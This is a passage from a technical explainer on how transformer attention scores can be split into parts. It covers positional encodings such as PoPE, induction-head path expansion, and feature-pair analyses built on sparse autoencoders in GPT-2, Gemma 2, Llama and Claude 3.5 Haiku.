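Gopalakrishnan and colleagues developed PoPE (Polar Coordinate Position Embedding) for this purpose. It gives each of a head's coordinates its own plane and its own rate of rotation. The content determines only the length of the vector in that plane, and a function called softplus keeps this length positive. The direction depends only on position. The score is

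$$s_{i,j} = \sum_c \mu^q_{i,c}\,\mu^k_{j,c}\cos(\omega_c d+\delta_c)$$

where the lengths $\mu$ come from the query and key, and $\delta_c$ is a trained constant. The tokens can change the height of each wave but no longer its phase. In the example with "_sap" and "Al", the two tokens could no longer have their peaks at different distances in the same plane.

The score is still not a sum of a content term and a position term. One token may have most of its length in fast planes and another in slow ones, so which of them scores higher can change with distance. If all the $\delta_c$ are zero, every pair of tokens scores highest at distance zero, because all the cosines equal 1 there and all the lengths are positive.

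Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested PoPE on a task that requires both token and position information. The model receives a string, one character from it and an offset, and has to name the character at that offset from the given one, for example three places to the left of "z". Models with rotary encoding averaged 11 per cent accuracy, while models with PoPE averaged 95 per cent.

The gains on ordinary text were much smaller. In models trained on OpenWebText, PoPE reduced perplexity from 21.55 to 21.33 with 124 million parameters and from 15.85 to 15.45 with 774 million. Replacing softplus with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, removes the influence of content on phase just as completely, but the 124-million-parameter model then had a perplexity of 21.55, the same as with rotary encoding. Separating content from phase is therefore not enough to explain the improvement on text, although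 it may well explain the result on the artificial task.

Øhrstrøm, Cabral Muchacho and colleagues (2026), in *Parabolic Positional Encoding*, return to a true sum, in models for images and other visual data. Their score has three terms:

$$s_{i,j} = \langle a_i,\,r_{ij}^2\rangle + \langle b_i,\,r_{ij}\rangle + q_i\,k_j^{\top}$$

The vector $r_{ij}$ is a trained linear function of the difference between the two positions. The first term squares the coordinates of $r_{ij}$ and reduces the score with distance, because the model keeps the entries of $a_i$ negative. The second term favours a direction, such as down and to the right, and the third compares the content at the two positions.

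The vectors $a_i$ and $b_i$ come from the current token, so position is not fully separate from content here either. But the context token appears only in the last term, so for a given current token, the attention weight is exactly a positional kernel times a content factor. In GPT-2, this factorization is only approximate.

This structure did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset. At the training resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, the model classified 80.6 per cent of images correctly, compared with 80.3 per cent for rotary encoding. At 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, without further training, the figures were 74.9 and 42.3 per cent. Øhrstrøm and colleagues designed the method for visual data and did not set out to test it on language.

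## Splitting the score beyond the first layer

The heads in GPT-2's second block compute scores by the same formula as those in the first, each with its own $W^{QK}$ and $b^{QK}$, but their input has more parts. Apart from constant biases, the vector at "iens" has 15 parts: the token embedding, the position embedding, the outputs of the 12 first-layer heads and the output of the first MLP. With $m$ parts, the comparison term expands into $m^2$ terms and the self-assertion term into $m$. The first layer's two parts therefore give six terms, the second layer's 15 give 240, and the last layer's 145 give 21,170.

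Most of the 240 terms can't be tabulated in advance, because they contain outputs of the first layer's heads or MLP, which depend nonlinearly on the whole preceding text. A computer can easily handle 240 terms, and for any one text they still add up exactly to the score. But while the first layer has about 51 million possible input vectors, the second layer has, at position 500 alone, one for every possible sequence of 501 tokens, which is more than $10^{2000}$.

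### Following paths through attention layers

Elhage and colleagues removed the MLPs and held the attention weights fixed. Each head's output is then a linear function of its input, so the expansion can continue through the first layer. Let $W^{OV}_h$ be the product of head $h$'s value and output matrices. Without biases and layer normalisation, a second-layer score is

$$s_{i,j} = \Bigl(x_i + \sum_{h,k}\alpha^h_{i,k}\,x_k W^{OV}_h\Bigr)\,W^{QK}\,\Bigl(x_j + \sum_{h,l}\alpha^h_{j,l}\,x_l W^{OV}_h\Bigr)^{\top}$$

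With 12 heads in the first layer, this product has 169 terms. One involves no first-layer head, 12 involve a head only on the query side, 12 involve one only on the key side, and 144 involve one on each side. Elhage and colleagues call the influence of earlier heads on queries Q-composition and their influence on keys K-composition. The matrices in each term come from the model weights, but the attention weights $\alpha$ come from running the model on a text.

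Some heads attend so predictably that the text hardly matters. If a first-layer head gives all its attention to the previous token, its K-composition term is

$$x_i\,W^{QK}\,W^{OV\top}\,x_{j-1}^{\top}$$

This term compares the current token with the token just before the context position. Suppose a text contains "sapiens", split into "_sap" and "iens", and later "_sap" again. When the second "_sap" is the current token, the term can give "iens" a high score because "_sap" came before it, which makes the head an induction head.

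Elhage and colleagues found this mechanism in a two-layer model. To measure composition from the weights, they multiplied the matrices of two heads and compared the size of the product with the size expected from random matrices. The only composition that stood out was K-composition between a single first-layer head and several second-layer heads. They later reported that a bug had introduced an error into their diagram of these measurements. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token. The second-layer heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens.

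The expansion grows quickly with depth. In a model with as many layers and heads as GPT-2 small but no MLPs, each attention layer has 13 routes, one through each of its 12 heads and one that bypasses them all. A last-layer score would therefore have about 1.8 trillion paths on the query side and as many on the key side. MLPs are a more basic obstacle because they remain nonlinear even when the attention weights are fixed. They contain two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many heads interact with them, so Elhage and colleagues estimate that less than a third of the parameters can be understood without them.

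### Position and context parts from averages

Song and Zhong do not trace where a vector's parts come from. They run a model on about 6,400 pieces of text, collect the internal vectors at one layer, and split the vector at position $i$ of text $n$ into four parts:

$$x_{n,i} = \bar{x} + \mathrm{pos}_i + \mathrm{ctx}_n + \mathrm{resid}_{n,i}$$

The position part $\mathrm{pos}_i$ is the average over texts, and the context part $\mathrm{ctx}_n$ is the average over positions, each minus the overall average $\bar{x}$. The residual part is what remains.

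An invented example with one coordinate shows the calculation:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text A** | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Text B** | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| **Average** | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The value 11 is the overall average of 5, plus 2 for its position, plus 3 for its text, plus a residual of 1.

The context part cannot help a head choose between context tokens if $\sigma$ is constant. All the tokens a head can attend to are in the same text, so they have the same $\mathrm{ctx}_n$, and the softmax cancels its contribution to the keys. Apart from position, whatever distinguishes "_sap" from its neighbours must then be in the residual part. Song and Zhong acknowledge that this part is not negligible and contains information about specific tokens, but they did not study it closely.

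For attention scores, they combine the context and residual parts into one vector, $\mathrm{cvec}$. Ignoring the overall average, the score has four terms:

$$\mathrm{pos}_i W^{QK}\mathrm{pos}_j^{\top} + \mathrm{pos}_i W^{QK}\mathrm{cvec}_j^{\top} + \mathrm{cvec}_i W^{QK}\mathrm{pos}_j^{\top} + \mathrm{cvec}_i W^{QK}\mathrm{cvec}_j^{\top}$$

These terms correspond to $T^{pp}$, $T^{pe}$, $T^{ep}$ and $T^{ee}$ in the first layer. In more than 43 per cent of GPT-2's heads, the purely positional term is highest at the current token for over 80 per cent of positions. Because the position parts change smoothly from one position to the next, nearby tokens also get high values. The positional preference for nearby tokens therefore extends well beyond the first layer.

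The split also helps explain what induction heads do. Song and Zhong found that the purely positional term accounts for most of the attention to neighbouring tokens, while the term with $\mathrm{cvec}$ on both sides accounts for attention to identical tokens and to the tokens that followed them. Induction heads therefore match content rather than relying on a memorised distance.

The method works best for models that add position embeddings. The table gives averages over all layers on OpenWebText. Relative size compares the position part with the whole vector after subtracting the overall average. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the position and context parts.

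| Model | Position encoding | Directions in position part | Relative size | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | learned | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | learned | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | rotary | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

BLOOM and Llama 2 add no position vector to their input, so their position parts must arise inside the layers. These parts are small, and their overlap with the context parts is above the random baseline of about 0.1. In Llama 2, the split also leaves out the rotation of queries and keys, which directly affects the scores.

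Only $W^{QK}$ comes from the model weights here. The position parts are averages of everything earlier layers have added at a position, so computing even these requires running the model. They seem fairly stable across types of text, since GPT-2's position part has about as many directions on computer code (11.5) as on web pages.

### Learned features as parts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates an internal vector by a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. It first computes an activation for each dictionary entry, then uses the activations to rebuild the vector:

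$$z = f(x\,W_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = z\,W_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The function $f$ sets most activations to zero. Each row of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a feature vector, $v_a$ for feature $a$. Researchers train the autoencoder on vectors collected from a running model, so that $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ even though few features are active. They hope that each feature stands for one recognisable property, such as "this token is a first name". Single neurons often don't, like the neuron for "prime factors" and "Schönhe".

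With $\epsilon_i$ for the error that remains, the vector at position $i$ is

$$x_i = \sum_a z_{i,a}\,v_a + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \epsilon_i$$

and the score, leaving layer normalisation aside, is

$$s_{i,j} = \sum_{a,b} z_{i,a}\,z_{j,b}\;v_a W^{QK} v_b^{\top} + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

The token term in GPT-2's first layer is a special case in which each vocabulary entry is a feature and exactly one feature is active at each position, always with activation 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of informal research notes, describes token embeddings as a basis for very simple features in early layers. It also describes the induction head in terms of features, where a feature for token X on the query side gets a high score with a feature for "the previous token was X" on the key side.

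A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 268 million feature pairs for each head. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, only 10,000 of these pairs contribute to the score between those positions.

### Feature pairs on a given prompt

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used this expansion in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* to explain individual predictions of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They ran the model on a prompt, calculated every term in a head's score and sorted the terms by size. The pair scores come from the parameters of the model and the autoencoder, while the activations come from the prompt.

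One prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". In the heads that carry "Sally" to the last token, features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles produce high attention scores. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". Because the intervention changed only what entered the scores, the result is good evidence that these features direct the attention.

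At an earlier step in the same example, heads at the first "Sally" attend back to "Aunt" mainly because first-name features in the query match features for titles before names in the key. Content can therefore lead a head to the previous token. Kamath and colleagues did not examine position, which would matter if the text contained several titles.

They also found a counterpart of $T^{e}$, the general preference for certain context tokens. In a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", the query-side bias gives high scores to name features whatever the current token is. In a multiple-choice question, it gives high scores to features that mark a correct answer. Other query features strengthen this effect when the model has to choose an option.

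For statements such as "the color of a banana is yellow", one group of heads gives a higher score when yellow features in the query meet banana features in the key, and a lower score when the query has red features. In another group, the signs are reversed. When Kamath and colleagues replaced yellow with red on the query side of these heads, the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished correct from incorrect sums.

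These lists explain scores, not attention weights. A head may attend to "Sally" because the score there is high or because negative terms lower the scores elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues can calculate those negative terms but have to look for the important ones by hand. The autoencoder's error can also hide part of the mechanism. In the multiple-choice example, it kept them from tracing how the model recognises the correct answer.

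### Feature pairs from model weights

Once an autoencoder exists, its pair scores require no further text. The LessWrong post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* tried this for one layer of Gemma 2, combining features from layer 12 with the heads of layer 13. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, did it for all layers of two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They calculate

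$$s_{a,b} = \frac{\bigl(N(v_a)W^Q\bigr)\bigl(N(v_b)W^K\bigr)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}$$

where $N$ is the next layer's normalisation applied to one feature vector alone. For each query feature, they apply the softmax over all the key features in the dictionary, as if these were competing for attention.

A feature counts as a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95 per cent of this simulated attention goes to ten key features. A feature counts as a key hub if it receives, on average, more than 25 per cent of the attention from the ten query features that attend to it most.

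| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

In both Gemma models, the numbers rise and fall with a period of two layers. These models alternate between local and full attention layers, so the tables do reflect something about the architecture. Llama does not alternate and has no such pattern.

Liu and Deng also tested the tables on real text. They took the prompt that activates a feature most strongly, removed the feature and measured the change in attention in the next layer. As a control, they removed another feature that was active at the same position and had a feature vector of similar length. Removing a query specialist changed the attention weights more than removing the control did in 93 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer, and the change was typically about 100 times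 as large. Removing a key hub had a larger effect than removing the control in 88 to 98 per cent of pairs, but the median change in average attention from later tokens was at most 0.3 percentage points.

The control is weaker than it looks because removing a feature subtracts its vector times its activation, and Liu and Deng report matching only the vectors. The specialist was at its peak activation on the chosen prompt, whereas the control feature only had to be active. Part of the large difference may therefore come from removing a longer vector. Matching the product of activation and vector length would show whether it does.

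The formula also omits rotation, although Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 use rotary position encoding. It therefore gives only the static part $G(0)$, the score at distance zero. A table for neighbouring tokens would need $G(1)$ instead.

Normalisation is another approximation, because the model normalises the whole vector rather than each feature separately. Liu and Deng found that rankings with and without their normalisation agree closely, with average Spearman correlations between 0.88 and 0.99. Neither version uses the divisors from real text, so this agreement does not measure the error from leaving them out.

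### What a pair score leaves open

The product of query, matrix and key has the same form in every layer, so any way of writing the input as a sum also splits the score. GPT-2's parameters already contain the complete list of parts for the first layer. Later layers need a dictionary learned from activations, and the split depends on which dictionary is used. Suppose one feature has a pair score of 20 with another. A larger dictionary might replace the first feature with two that are always active together, each with half the original vector. Each pair would then score 10, but the total score and the model's attention would be unchanged. Liu and Deng suggest that such splitting partly explains the low figures for Llama, whose autoencoders have twice as many features as Gemma's.

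A high pair score also doesn't show that the pair matters in practice. If two features have a pair score of 2 and activations of 4 and 5, they add 40 to the attention score. A pair with a score of 12 adds nothing if one of its features is inactive, and the features in some pairs may never be active in the same text. The pair score therefore measures a capacity, as does Bento's $\rho$, which researchers can also compute at any layer. Liu and Deng's softmax over the dictionary adds a further distortion because it makes features compete, whereas in the model positions compete, each with the combined score of all its active features.

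Feature tables could still supply an entry missing from the account of detokenization, one for a prefix such as "Lay" in "L|ay|la". An autoencoder trained on the input to the second block might have a feature for that prefix, active at "ay". If second-layer heads used this feature to rebuild the name, it should have higher pair scores with the features at "la" than features for unrelated prefixes do, and removing it from the keys on real text should reduce attention from "la" to "ay".
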